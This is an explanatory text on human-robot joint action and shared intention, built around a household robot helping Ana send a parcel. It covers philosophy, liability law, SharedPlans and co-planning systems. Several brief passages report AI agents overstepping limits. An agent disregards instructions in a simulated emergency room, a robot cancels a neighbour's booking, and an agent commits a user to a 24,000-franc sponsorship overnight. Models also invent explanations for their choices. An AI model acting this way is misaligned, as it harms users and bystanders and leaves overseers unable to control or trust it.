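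### How a wrong inference shows in the joint work

The clearest sign that the machine has misunderstood the person is that the person starts correcting it. Ana puts back the shopping bags the robot brought, rephrases what she said, or takes over the task. In the map sessions, participants tended to send messages repairing a misunderstanding when they felt out of step with their partner. An evaluator can count such repairs without knowing how the robot works.

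An assistant may also make the work go worse. One version of the PPO assistant in Minecraft placed or removed so many wrong blocks that the simulated person completed 62% of the house, compared with 71% alone, and needed slightly more actions to do it. Other versions built nothing, and the person's results stayed about the same. A robot too unsure of Ana's goal to act would look equally harmless, so evaluators have to compare her work with and without the robot to see that it isn't helping.

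A wrong inference can also go unnoticed when the robot does exactly what it was told. If it brings one roll of tape for two boxes, it has done what Ana said and would get full marks on a test of instruction following. The mistake becomes clear only when she has to send it back for the second roll.

To find the cause, evaluators need the probabilities the robot assigned to each goal before it acted, and they need to ask Ana afterwards where she was going. On the occasions when the robot gave the depot a probability of about 0.76, she should have been going there about three times in four. If she was going there only half the time, β may be too high, the prior may be wrong, or the hall may be weaker evidence of her goal than the robot assumes. Evaluators should check this on occasions when the robot only watched. Once it has handed Ana the parcel, she may take it to the depot simply because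 she is holding it.

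## Deciding whether the machine can share an intention

Once the robot has worked out that Ana is sending the parcel, it can help her, but whether it can send the parcel *with* her is a separate question. A lamp helps Ana pack, but nobody would say that she and the lamp are packing together. A designer has to decide whether the robot is more like a lamp or a flatmate, because people trust the two differently and expect different things of them when something goes wrong.

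Whether a machine can share an intention depends on what acting together requires, which philosophers dispute. They use "shared intention" for whatever makes it true that "we intend to do this together". According to the *Glossary* of Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, most agree only that it is "neither shared nor intention". Butterfill and Sebanz (2011) point out in *Joint Action* that few researchers think two people can literally have one intention between them, as siblings have one mother.

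### Searle's we-intentions

In a 1990 example, John Searle describes people in a park who run to a central shelter when it starts to rain, each to keep dry. He then imagines that they are dancers, and that running to the shelter is part of an outdoor ballet. The movements could be identical, but only the dancers are doing something together. Searle concluded that each dancer has a "we-intention", which cannot be reduced to any combination of "I" intentions and beliefs about the others. He refused to explain it by a group mind, a reluctance that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* calls understandable but perhaps dogmatic.

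On Searle's account, Ana could have a we-intention about the parcel even if the robot had no intentions, because a we-intention is a state of one person's mind. She would then be wrong to think she had a partner, and Searle would have said that she was, since he considered intentionality a biological phenomenon. His account gives engineers little to build or test, because the example deliberately makes the behaviour the same in both cases.

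### Bratman's interlocking intentions

Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, does without a special kind of intention. He starts from his theory of how one person's plans organise her actions over time, and adds conditions about the other person. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

1. Each intends that they travel together, where "together" so far means no more than being on the same plane.
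2. Each intends this to happen partly by way of the other's intention.
3. Each intends that their sub-plans mesh, meaning that all of them can succeed together, and that the two respond to each other on the way.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All this is out in the open between them.

The requirement to act by way of the other's intention excludes a case in which two people each plan to get the other to Boston by throwing him into the boot of a car. Ana would be doing something similar if she switched the robot off and wheeled it to the depot with the parcel on its tray. Threats are a harder case, because someone who gives in to a threat may still form the intention.

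Helping follows from these conditions without a separate rule. If I intend that we travel together, and I know that you can't manage your luggage, carrying it for you is a means to what I intend. Similarly, a robot with the goal that it and Ana send the parcel together has a reason to fetch the tape she can't reach.

People may depend on each other because the trip is no fun alone, because they need each other's help, or because they have exchanged promises. With the parcel, either Ana or the robot could do the whole job alone at 16:10, but by 16:22 it takes both of them, because one agent would need 40 minutes and only 38 are left.

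Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for a shared intention. He allows that other mechanisms may also produce one, so a robot that fails one condition might still share an intention. His theory is about what he calls "modest sociality", which excludes asymmetric authority, according to *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science*. Ana can switch the robot off and it has no such power over her, so even a robot that met all five conditions would be an unusual case for the theory. Some critics find the conditions too easy to meet. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) mentions two people who meet at a bank, each for his own strategic gain, and might satisfy the conditions without any real collective agency.

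### Gilbert's joint commitment

In Margaret Gilbert's example, two people are out for a walk together. If one turns off without a word, the other has a complaint that a stranger who happened to be walking alongside would not have. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, explains this by a joint commitment, which the parties make together and none can cancel alone. The commitment gives them obligations to each other, and anyone who wants to leave early needs the others' agreement. In her view, these obligations are not in general moral.

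Suppose the printer jams and the robot goes off to vacuum without telling Ana. If the two are jointly committed, the robot has failed to do something it owed her. But a joint commitment binds Ana too. If she decided at 16:00 to keep the parcel after all, she would need the robot's agreement to stop, and it could rebuke her for stopping without it, which few people would want from a robot.

Bratman denies that shared intentions always bring obligations. He questions whether they do in trivial activities, such as walking together for a moment, or immoral ones, such as torturing someone together. He also imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play together, and their intentions and skills explain how. He says obligations are common in joint action, but each needs its own moral defence. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*,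 he concludes that the theory of shared intention doesn't need joint commitment as a basic element.

In her reply, *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, Gilbert imagines a designer called Dee who compares creatures built on Bratman's theory with creatures built on Gilbert's. Dee expects the Gilbert-style creatures to be more reliable, because they understand that they can't cancel a commitment alone and that the others may rebuke them, but she worries that fear of rebukes will make them unhappy. Engineers can get some of the reliability without the rebukes by programming a robot to report when it drops a task, as in the joint persistent goals of Levesque and colleagues.

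Gilbert argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people can share an intention without having matching personal intentions. If so, a robot's lack of an inner life matters less, and the main question is whether anyone can hold it to a commitment.

### Team reasoning and collective goals

Suppose Ana is at work and can't contact the robot. She can come home and deliver the parcel on foot, or book a courier. The robot can leave the packed parcel in the hall for her, or take it down to the street for the courier. If both choose the walk, the delivery is worth 30 euros to Ana. If both choose the courier, it is worth 22 euros after the 8-euro fee. If they choose differently, the parcel doesn't go. Asking "What should I do, given what the other will do?" tells each agent only to match the other's choice. In team reasoning, an agent instead asks "What should *we* do?", sees that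 walking is best, and does its part.

Butterfill and Sebanz describe Elisabeth Pacherie's proposal that agents share an intention when each thinks of herself as a member of the team, works out which action is best for the team as a whole, and therefore intends to do her part. The agents need to recognise each other's goals, but not each other's beliefs or intentions. They could share an intention without knowing it.

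A planner can easily find the best joint plan and carry out its own part. It is less clear whether a robot that does this thinks of itself as a team member. The robot also has no obvious stake in the result, so "best for the team" means best for Ana, as it does in an assistance game. Team reasoning also may not require an agent to help when the others could manage alone. If Ana, her sister and the robot are all at home and any two of them could do the task, the robot may conclude that it needn't join in.

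Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia's notion of a collective goal requires still less. A collective goal is an outcome to which several agents' actions are directed, where this is not just a matter of each action being directed to it separately. The definition doesn't specify what mental states, if any, produce the actions. If Ana packs while the robot prints, and each adjusts to the other so that the parcel gets to the depot, its arrival is plausibly their collective goal. But because the notion requires so little, Ana can't tell from their having a collective goal whether she can rely on the robot to continue.

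| Account | What acting together takes | Ana and the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | A we-intention in each participant | Ana can have one, the robot can't |
| Bratman | Interlocking intentions that are out in the open (sufficient, perhaps not necessary) | Possible, if a stored goal counts as an intention |
| Gilbert | A commitment that neither can cancel alone | Possible only if people can hold the robot to it |
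| Team reasoning | Each finds the best joint plan and does her part | The robot can do the calculation; whether it identifies with a team is disputed |
| Collective goals | Actions directed to one outcome as a set | Yes |

A designer may not have to choose a single theory of shared intention. Butterfill (2025) argues that each of the main strategies for explaining shared intention correctly describes some cases that the others don't. People can sometimes make a theory true by acting on it, because ideas about the mind also serve as norms that people try to meet. Two flatmates who treat every errand as a joint commitment may come to have joint commitments. Whether Ana and the robot could do the same depends on whether a robot can try to meet a norm or can only behave as its program requires.

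### What present machines can do

Machines already perform several of the functions that Bratman describes. A planner can check that Ana's steps mesh with the robot's, for instance that they don't both need the kitchen table at 16:25. Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans account defines such joint plans precisely. AssistanceZero responded to players' corrections, and CLIPS helped by fetching a key that the person needed but hadn't asked for.

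These functions are less useful if the machine's own intentions are unstable. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that engineers have to give AI agents the capacity for consistency and unity of purpose, a requirement that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked. The requirement applies to shared intention because Bratman derives the coordination of two people from the consistency of each. A language-model agent that books the courier and also sets off with the parcel lacks the individual consistency that sharing an intention requires. A BDI architecture has an advantage because it can check its stored intentions for conflicts.

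Three further requirements are disputed:

- **Commitment.** Engineers can program a robot to keep a goal until Ana releases it. But people usually hold someone to a commitment by demanding, blaming and forgiving, and it is doubtful that any of this makes sense with a robot.
- **Common knowledge.** The robot can store "Ana knows that the label is ready" and even "Ana knows that I know". Sceptics deny that this is genuine common knowledge. The objection may not matter, because Ludwig (2007), in *Collective Intentional Behavior from the Standpoint of Semantics*, argues that even people can act together intentionally without it.
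- **Understanding.** A language model can explain why parcels need labels. Philosophers disagree about whether it understands the explanation, and whether it needs to.

### Arguments for machine partners

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby argue that some interactions with machines are a minimal kind of joint action, somewhere between using a tool and working with a person. They first reject two reasons for ruling machines out as participants in joint action.

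One reason to doubt that a machine can share an intention comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. On his view, nobody can intend to pour coffee without also believing that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour and much else, so an agent has either a whole network of such attitudes or none. Strasser and Wilby reply that small children act jointly with others before they have such a network, and that an all-or-nothing view cannot account for children's gradual development. The other reason is Searle's claim that intentionality is biological. Strasser and Wilby reply that biology may be just one way to realise agency.

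These replies remove obstacles, but they don't show that any particular machine is an agent. Small children may lack adult concepts, but they have feelings and wants of their own. Other philosophers have lowered the requirements without settling the matter for machines. In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow develops an account for agents that don't make plans, such as small children and some animals. In *Intentional cooperation*, Blomberg argues that people can cooperate without intentions about each other's intentions, by acting as if to achieve the goal of a single, properly functioning body.

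Strasser and Wilby recommend treating a machine partner as fully rational about means but not rational at all about ends. For example, Ana decides that the parcel should go today, and she treats the robot as the expert on how to send it. This approach allows for a serious difference between machine and human partners. In true collaboration, they say, both parties intend the end, so a cook who helps to make a hollandaise at gunpoint isn't really collaborating. No existing machine clearly intends an end in this sense, because a designer or user supplies its goals.

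The division between means and ends seems too simple for current language-model agents. When an agent in the simulated emergency room treats the sickest patients first, against its instructions, it at least seems to be reconsidering an end. Ana also should not defer completely to the robot about means, given what it might do with the neighbour's booking.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* makes the bolder claim that people and machines can together form a single collective agent. They need aligned goals, complementary abilities and stable interaction, but no shared consciousness. Critics object that these criteria would count ordinary tools as parts of an agent. In response, the paper distinguishes contributions that help to constitute the joint agent from those that are merely useful to it. Even if this distinction works, it doesn't make the robot Ana's partner, because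 her hand also helps to constitute the agent that packs the box, and she doesn't share an intention with her hand.

### Arguments against machine partners

Yan (2025), in *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate*, argues that a machine can be a functional collaborator but not an authentic one. A functional collaborator takes turns, offers other points of view and contributes to the task. An authentic one also shares mental states with its partner, and each recognises the other as conscious. Yan follows Searle and others in holding that AI systems process symbols without understanding or experience, and so can't meet these conditions.

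The argument that machines can't share an intention because they aren't conscious assumes that sharing an intention requires consciousness. Bratman's five conditions don't mention consciousness, though he wrote them for human beings. Someone who accepts his account could therefore agree that machines aren't conscious and still reject the conclusion.

Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, base their objection on how people give reasons for what they do. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the whole plan, but if someone asks why he is doing it, he can refer the question to the captain. This deference lets people act together even though most of them understand only part of what they are doing. They argue that an AI system can't take the captain's role because it isn't a conscious "other" who understands the purpose and can answer for it, and that better simulation wouldn't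 change this.

The robot can still give Ana some kind of answer. If she asks why it printed a second label, a BDI program can look up the goal that led to the action, such as replacing a smudged label. A language model may instead make up a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Zhang and Varshney would regard neither answer as genuine reason-giving, but Ana can rely on the first much more than the second.

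Recent work on language models supports a similar distinction between successful communication and participation. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on theories in which communication succeeds through the receiver's interpretation, whatever happens inside the sender. On this view, Ana can learn from the robot's message that the printer has jammed even if the robot understands nothing, but the robot can't take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, which involves being accountable to shared norms.

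*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) examines the philosopher Grindrod's argument that language models' words really are about things, because the models produce them by exploiting a mapping between their internal states and the world. Even if he is right, that leaves open whether a model does the mapping intentionally. The paper finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or forms of agency that people attribute to them in certain contexts. This lack of evidence is a reason not to assume that Ana has a partner, though it doesn't prove that she can't have one.

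### Responsibility and liability

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses Bratman's conditions to work out who should pay when an agent causes harm. Yao denies that current systems meet the conditions, but argues that agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Because agents respond to feedback, break goals into steps and keep track of long conversations, users relax their checks as if they were working with a competent colleague. Yao presents the conditions as necessary for joint action, which is more than Bratman claims. This does not undermine the legal argument, because Yao uses the conditions there only to find where an interaction went wrong.

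Yao wants courts to examine the log of the interaction and classify the step that caused the harm.

| What the log shows | Comparison in US law | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The person controls every step | An ordinary product | The usual product rules apply |
| The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the person controlled or approved the means |
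| The agent advises and the person acts | A professional relying on a consultant | The developer if the interface hid its uncertainty; the person if she ignored clear warnings |
| The agent pursues a new goal that nobody gave it | An employee who leaves his work for purposes of his own | The developer, under strict product liability |

In one of Yao's cases, from March 2026, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so Yao compares the agent to a contractor. The same comparison would apply to the robot when it cancels the neighbour's booking to send Ana's parcel. The robot's maker might then be liable for letting it affect other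 people without asking Ana. If she had knowingly given it permission to cancel other people's bookings, her share of the liability would be larger.

A client can often avoid liability for a contractor's methods, but the injured person can then sue the contractor. The comparison with a robot is incomplete because nobody can collect damages from one. Yao would hold the developer liable because the developer decided what the agent could do unchecked. That reason would apply equally if the robot were a mere tool, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on the robot seeming to be a partner. Similarly, a 2025 California law stops those who develop, modify or use an AI system from using its autonomy alone as a defence.

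Yao's proposal concerns US law, and nobody has yet tested it against court decisions. It also relies on logs that the developer may control, so Yao wants courts to count missing or selective records against whoever was responsible for keeping them.

Strasser and Wilby would assign some moral responsibility to the machine within a limited domain. They suggest that people may deserve a smaller share when a machine is hard to predict or acts too fast for them to intervene. But even if Ana deserves a smaller share, the robot doesn't have to bear any, because the people who built and sold it could bear the rest.

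### Which design choices depend on the answer

Many design choices are the same whether the robot is a partner or a tool. The robot should mesh its steps with Ana's, respond when she changes hers, and tell her when the printer jams, because a missing label makes the parcel late in either case. The four duties Yao proposes for developers also apply in both cases. Agents should get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain they are and where their information comes from, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

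Whether the robot can share an intention affects how it should talk. If it says "We'll get this done, I promise", Ana may stop checking the printer. On Strasser and Wilby's view, "we" could be accurate for a narrow task, but on Yao's it strengthens an illusion that can cause harm. A designer who is unsure can have the robot say "I'll print the label and tell you if it fails", which is informative on either view.

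Whether the robot can share an intention also affects who may end the errand. A full joint commitment would give the robot a say in whether Ana stops, whereas a tool has no say and might not even report its own failure. Designers can make the commitment one-sided, so that the robot has to tell Ana before it gives up but she can cancel at any time. This keeps the protection that Gilbert's account gives Ana without assuming that she owes the robot anything.

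## Making a joint plan and dividing the work

At 16:20 Ana and the robot both want to get the parcel to the depot, and both are free to help. Together they can get it there by 16:55. But they don't have a joint plan yet, because they still have to settle which steps to take, who will do each one, and whether each can rely on the other to manage their steps. If Ana thinks they have settled one of these questions and the robot doesn't, a step may be done twice or not at all.

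SharedPlans is the most detailed account of what the two need. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, build it from individuals' beliefs and intentions, as Bratman does with shared intention. They meant it as a specification for designers to check their agents against, and didn't intend programs to run the logic directly.

### The conditions for a full SharedPlan

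Suppose Ana packs while the robot prints the label, and the robot then carries the parcel. They have a full SharedPlan to send it if:

1. They mutually believe that each of them intends that they send the parcel together. (Mutual belief means that each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.)
2. They mutually believe that they will use one particular recipe, here "pack, print, carry", along with its constraints, such as arriving by 17:00.
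3. For each step, one of them intends to do it, and they mutually believe that she or it does.
4. Whoever does a step has a complete plan for it, and they mutually believe that she or it has such a plan and is able to carry it out.
5. For each step, they mutually believe that the other party intends that the one doing it be able to do it.

If a step takes two, such as lifting a heavy box, the pair need a smaller SharedPlan for that step.

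The fourth condition lets Ana and the robot keep their recipes to themselves. Leaving out times and constraints, Grosz and Kraus require two things of the printing step:

∃R FIP(robot, print, R)

MB(∃R [CBA(robot, print, R) ∧ FIP(robot, print, R)])

FIP means that the robot has a full individual plan using recipe R, CBA means that it can bring about the step with R, and MB means that the robot and Ana mutually believe what follows. In the first line, R is a particular recipe, which the robot has to know. In the second line, "there is an R" is inside the mutual belief, so Ana only has to believe that the robot has some recipe that works. She doesn't need to know which file it opens. Similarly, the robot doesn't need to know how she wraps a vase.

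This saves a lot of talk, but it can hide conflicts. Grosz and Kraus give the example of Kate, who plans to use all the mushrooms in an appetizer because she doesn't know that Dan's lasagna needs some. If the robot's recipe ends with taping the label to the box, the robot may use the tape that Ana was counting on. Telling each other everything would prevent every such conflict, but it would take far too much communication. A remedy that needs less communication is to list in the recipes the resources that both parties might want, such as the tape.

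### Intending that a partner succeeds

Ana can intend *to* pack, but she can't intend to do the robot's printing, so Grosz and Kraus add a second attitude, intending *that* something be the case. Intending to do something commits an agent to working out how to do it and eventually doing it. Intending that a partner be able to do something commits the agent only to not knowingly adopting conflicting plans and to considering whether to help.

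The shared goal alone would not prevent such conflicts. In another of their examples, Kate and Dan own one lasagna pan. Kate could use it for her appetizer and still intend that they make dinner, since Dan could cook spaghetti instead of lasagna. She has to leave the pan for Dan only because she also intends that he be able to make the lasagna.

Grosz and Kraus give an agent a duty to consider helping when doing so would save it enough time or other resources over the whole activity to justify the effort. Suppose the robot passes the tape on its way to the printer. Picking it up takes ten seconds, and otherwise the robot would wait three minutes while Ana looked for it, so it considers bringing the tape. Grosz and Kraus also mention a more charitable version that counts savings to other agents, which seems better for a household robot. The robot's own time is worth little, so if it counted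 only its own savings, it might let Ana search.

Booking a courier is an example of contracting rather than collaborating. If Ana books one, she intends that he be able to collect the parcel, so she has a reason to leave the door unlocked. The courier intends to carry the parcel, but he needn't intend that Ana and the robot finish the label in time.

### When both assume that the other will carry the parcel

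Now suppose Ana and the robot never discussed who would carry the box. At 16:40 it is packed and labelled. Ana goes to answer her email, thinking the robot will take the box, and the robot goes to charge, having recorded that Ana will take it, so at 17:00 the box is still on the table.

Ana and the robot meet most of the conditions. Each intends that they send the parcel, they agree on the recipe, and somebody did both earlier steps. Each may also intend that the other be able to carry the parcel, and Ana may have cleared the hall for the robot. The third condition fails because neither intends to carry the parcel. Each has a belief about the other's intention, but the beliefs differ and both are false.

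A program that checks whether every step has an owner would miss this if it looked at only one version of the plan, because Ana's version assigns the step to the robot and the robot's assigns it to Ana. The check has to compare the two versions, which the robot can do by telling Ana "I have you down for carrying it" before 16:40.

### Plans that are still incomplete

People rarely have a full SharedPlan before they start. Grosz and Kraus also define a partial SharedPlan, in which the recipe may have gaps, somebody may not have worked out how to do a step, or a step may have no owner yet. To count as having a SharedPlan, the group must then have a full plan for completing the partial one. "We'll pack and print now, and decide at 16:35 who carries it" meets this requirement because both parties know the step is open and have a way to settle it. In the failed version, nothing prompts them to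 ask.

Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, add rules for changing such a plan. The parties' intentions about the joint activity must have the same content, and each party may update them only in line with a group decision. If Ana switches to a depot that closes at 18:00 without telling the robot, the robot will still head for the old one. Ana and the robot don't need equal votes, so a household could let Ana decide, as long as the robot is told what she decides.

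### Building the plan in conversation

COLLAGEN, which Charles Rich and Candace Sidner developed at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories in the 1990s, put these ideas into working software. Developers could attach it to an application so that a user and a software agent worked on the same task, each seeing what the other did. An early version helped people plan air travel. COLLAGEN kept a tree of goals and steps, together with a stack showing which goal the conversation was currently about. It interpreted each remark or action by asking how it advanced that goal:

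| What the remark or action settles | With the parcel |
|---|---|
| The goal | "Let's get this to the depot" |
| The recipe | "We could walk it there" |
| Who does a step | "I'll pack" |
| A missing detail | "The depot on Mill Street" |
| The step itself | The robot prints the label |

The agent could ask about anything still missing from the tree, such as who would do a particular step. However, somebody had to write the recipes for every application, and early users chose their remarks from menus. A language model can now interpret free speech, but a designer still needs something like the tree for the robot to notice that nobody has mentioned the carrying.

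In mixed-initiative planning, either the person or the program can propose the next change. NASA used such a planner, MAPGEN, for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. Scientists asked for more observations each day than a rover had time and energy for. MAPGEN combined an existing plan editor with an automated planner. An engineer could place an activity herself, ask the planner to fit in a few requests, or ask it to fit in as many as possible. When she moved an activity, the planner moved others where the constraints required it, but kept the plan as close as it could to the previous version.

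This last feature matters because a person has to understand a plan to take responsibility for it. The engineers tended to build plans in stages because a complete plan presented all at once was hard to follow. If Ana moved the packing from 16:00 to 16:10, a planner of this kind would shift the printing and carrying by ten minutes rather than switch to a new plan that used the courier.

### Dividing the steps by ability, effort and preference

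A planner that minimises only time will often find several equally good divisions of the work. Human-aware planners also take into account what each division is like for the person. One of them is HATP, from Rachid Alami's group at the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS. It breaks a task down with recipes, assigns each step to an agent able to do it, and produces a separate list of steps for each agent, marking where one has to wait for the other. HATP also penalises plans for social drawbacks, such as uneven effort or long waits for the person.

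A simple cost of this kind is

C = T + w · E + p,

where T is the number of minutes until the parcel arrives, E is the number of minutes Ana works, w is the weight on her effort, and p is a penalty for going against her preferences. In the table w is 0.5. The last column adds a penalty of 20 if the robot does the packing, because the parcel is a present that Ana wants to pack herself.

| Division of the work | T | E | Cost without the preference | Cost with it |
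|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana packs; robot prints and carries | 35 | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| Ana prints; robot packs and carries | 35 | 5 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Ana packs and carries; robot prints | 35 | 35 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Robot does everything | 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Three of the divisions are equally fast, so the choice between them depends on Ana's effort and preferences. With w above 1 and no preference about packing, the robot should do everything, provided it starts by 16:20. The weights are the weak point, because somebody has to choose them and Ana may not know her own. Hakli (2016) notes in *Cooperative Human–Robot Planning with Team Reasoning* that for robots assisting elderly people, comfort and ease of understanding the robot's behaviour matter more than efficiency.

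### Planning as one agent

Hakli's main proposal is that the parties start by planning as a group. Each party works out the best plan for the two of them as if they were a single agent with two bodies, then takes its own part from that plan. This extends team reasoning from single actions to whole plans. In many other systems, each agent first makes its own plan, and the agents then adjust their plans until they fit together.

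In his example, a person and a robot are building a tower. One of them has to place the first brick, and each would rather the other did it. The first number in each cell below is the outcome's value to the person, and the second is its value to the robot.

| | Robot takes the brick | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes the brick | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| Person waits | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the robot does, the person does better by waiting (4 against 0, or 2 against 1). The same is true of the robot, so both wait and nobody builds the tower.

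Giving the person and the robot the same values helps, but it doesn't settle who should take the brick. Suppose they agree that the outcome is worth 4 if only the person takes it (she is closer), 3 if only the robot does, 2 if both wait and 0 if both reach for it. Each one's best choice still depends on the other's. If they use team reasoning, they both pick the combination worth 4, so the person takes the brick and the robot waits.

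The method assumes that both parties evaluate plans the same way and find the same best plan. Hakli lists five situations in which they usually still have to communicate: the plan leaves details open, it defines roles without assigning them, something unexpected happens, several plans tie for best, or the parties search differently and reach different plans. Ties are common in a kitchen. If only time matters, it makes no difference whether Ana packs and the robot prints or the other way round, and both may reach for the tape. An action can sometimes break the tie without words. Once Ana is holding the tape, the robot can discard the plans in which it packs.

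Hakli did not test the method, but he expects it to reduce the need for negotiation and make robots more predictable. That is plausible when the goal is clear, as with a parcel at a depot, but less so when the robot has only a rough idea of what Ana values.

### Dividing tasks through dialogue

A robot can also treat the division of work as something to infer, and speak up when it is unsure. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, built such an agent for a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which new orders arrive during play. The agent assigns a probability to every possible allocation of tasks, ta, and updates it from what the players do and say:

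P(ta | H) ∝ P(ta) · Π P(aₜ | sₜ, ta) · P(zₜ | ta)

H is the history so far, aₜ is the players' actions at time t, sₜ is the state of the kitchen and zₜ is what the players say. A language model estimates the last factor, which is how likely those words would be under each allocation. The agent announces what it thinks the allocation is when its uncertainty, measured as entropy, reaches 70% of the maximum.

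With two possible allocations, the agent speaks whenever the more likely one has a probability below about 81%. Suppose Ana's robot starts at 50% for "Ana packs, I print" and sees her walk towards the table, where the box and the laptop both are. If the probability of that walk is 0.6 when she means to pack and 0.4 when she doesn't, the robot's estimate rises to 60%. This is still below 81%, so the robot says what it believes. She answers "I've got the box", which has a probability of 0.9 if she is packing and 0.1 if she isn't. The estimate rises to 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 93%, and the robot goes to print.

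Groholski and colleagues found that communication made little difference when both agents could see the whole kitchen, because each could infer the other's task by watching. When each agent could see only its own part of the kitchen and a shared counter, the agent finished 18 time steps sooner on average with communication than without it. The average speed-up was 0.585, meaning the agent took roughly 60% longer without communication. An ordinary language-model agent that chose its actions directly did not complete the orders in any configuration.

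The result supports talking about the division of work mainly when the partner is out of sight. The evidence is thin, with only two kitchen layouts, at most three orders and six runs per configuration. Messages also carried no penalty and always arrived. A person would soon tire of an agent that announced its beliefs whenever its confidence fell below 81%.

### Co-planning with language-model agents

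Most recent work on joint planning concerns office tasks, where a language model drafts a plan and a person revises it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Microsoft system in which a lead agent asks about anything unclear in the request, then lists the steps in plain language and names the agent that will do each one. The person can edit the list directly or ask for changes in a message, and nothing runs until she accepts it. If the plan later needs changing, the system drafts a new one for her approval.

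The person counts as a member of the team, so the lead agent can assign her steps, such as solving a CAPTCHA, though it is instructed to try the other agents first. When she accepts the plan, the team partly meets the conditions for a SharedPlan, because both sides then have the same recipe. Her acceptance is weaker evidence that she intends to do her own steps, especially any that the lead agent assigns partway through the task.

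Mozannar and colleagues suggest that planning together could help in four ways. It could expose a misunderstanding before the agent has spent an hour on it, let the person plan the parts she can plan better than the agent, make the agent's work easier to follow, and let her add what she knows. For example, the agent may plan to buy a laptop charger on Amazon when the person knows that only Microsoft officially sells it. The system's scores on standard web benchmarks don't test these hypotheses, because the researchers removed the person for those runs.

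*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets a person and an agent move back and forth between planning and doing. The plan sits inside a researcher's own document, where she can reassign any step to herself or the agent, correct a step's result, and change later steps accordingly. If an edit makes the rest of the plan incoherent, Cocoa proposes new steps to follow the edit. In a laboratory study, 16 researchers worked on questions from their own projects with both Cocoa and a chat window that used the same underlying agent. They could steer Cocoa better than the chat window and found it no harder to use. Seven researchers then used Cocoa for a week and valued being able to specify who did what.

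Before building Cocoa, Feng and colleagues interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted help finding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said their ideas came from tinkering with the material. An agent that took over the tinkering because it was faster would divide the work wrongly, just as the robot would if it packed Ana's present.

### How people steer a plan, and how models revise it

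*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how people edit plans. The researchers drew each plan as a graph of steps and gave 13 people from one research laboratory eight faulty plans each to repair. In one version of the system, people could comment on the whole plan or change single steps by hand. The other version also let them comment on a selected part and have the model merge or split steps.

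The extra tools made the work feel easier, but the plans were slightly worse. People switched constantly between methods, sending messages to make large changes and editing by hand to make small repairs. They thought commenting on the whole plan took little effort but was risky, because the model might break something that had been fine. Ten of the 13 participants checked the plan before running it, and three ran it early to see what failed. As sessions went on (the longest took nearly three hours), participants got tired and began to accept plausible results without checking them.

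He and colleagues also tested how well a model makes requested changes, using 1,150 plans they had broken on purpose. The table shows how often a revised plan for a maths problem produced the right answer, counting only revisions the system could apply.

| What the model does | All changes | Adding a step | Rewording a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the whole plan | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Rewrites the selected part, seeing only that part | 55% | 13% | 90% |
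| Rewrites the selected part, seeing the whole plan | 66% | 38% | 88% |
| Lists single edits for the system to apply | 55% | 27% | 91% |

Rewriting the whole plan was the most reliable method overall and left 97% to 100% of the other steps unchanged, although participants distrusted it. Local changes worked well for rewording but badly for adding a step, because a new step usually has to connect to others. For example, if Ana asks to add "buy tape" before "pack", the departure time also has to change. The instructions may explain part of the difference between the two methods, because they named steps by number when the model rewrote the whole plan but not when it rewrote a selected part.

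### Editing a plan, approving it or doing without one

Involving a person in the planning doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju varied how much 248 people took part in planning and in execution while an agent did everyday tasks such as booking flights. Involvement in execution improved the agent's performance considerably, but Feng and colleagues point out that it took a lot of mental effort. People also tended to trust wrong plans that looked plausible.

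No study described here compares all three arrangements directly, so the table is a judgement based on several partial comparisons. Cocoa's advantage over chat, for instance, could come from the visible plan, the ability to edit it, or moving between planning and doing.

| Arrangement | What it costs the person | Errors it tends to catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She edits the plan | The most effort before the work starts, including checking her own changes | Missing steps, a bad division of work, facts that only she knows | Edits that break a later step; anything she is too tired to check |
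| She approves the plan | One careful reading | A wrong goal, a means she would refuse, a step without an owner | Plausible mistakes |
| There is no explicit plan | Almost nothing at first, then watching and repairing | Errors that show in the results while there is time to fix them | Steps that each party leaves to the other; early actions that nobody can undo |

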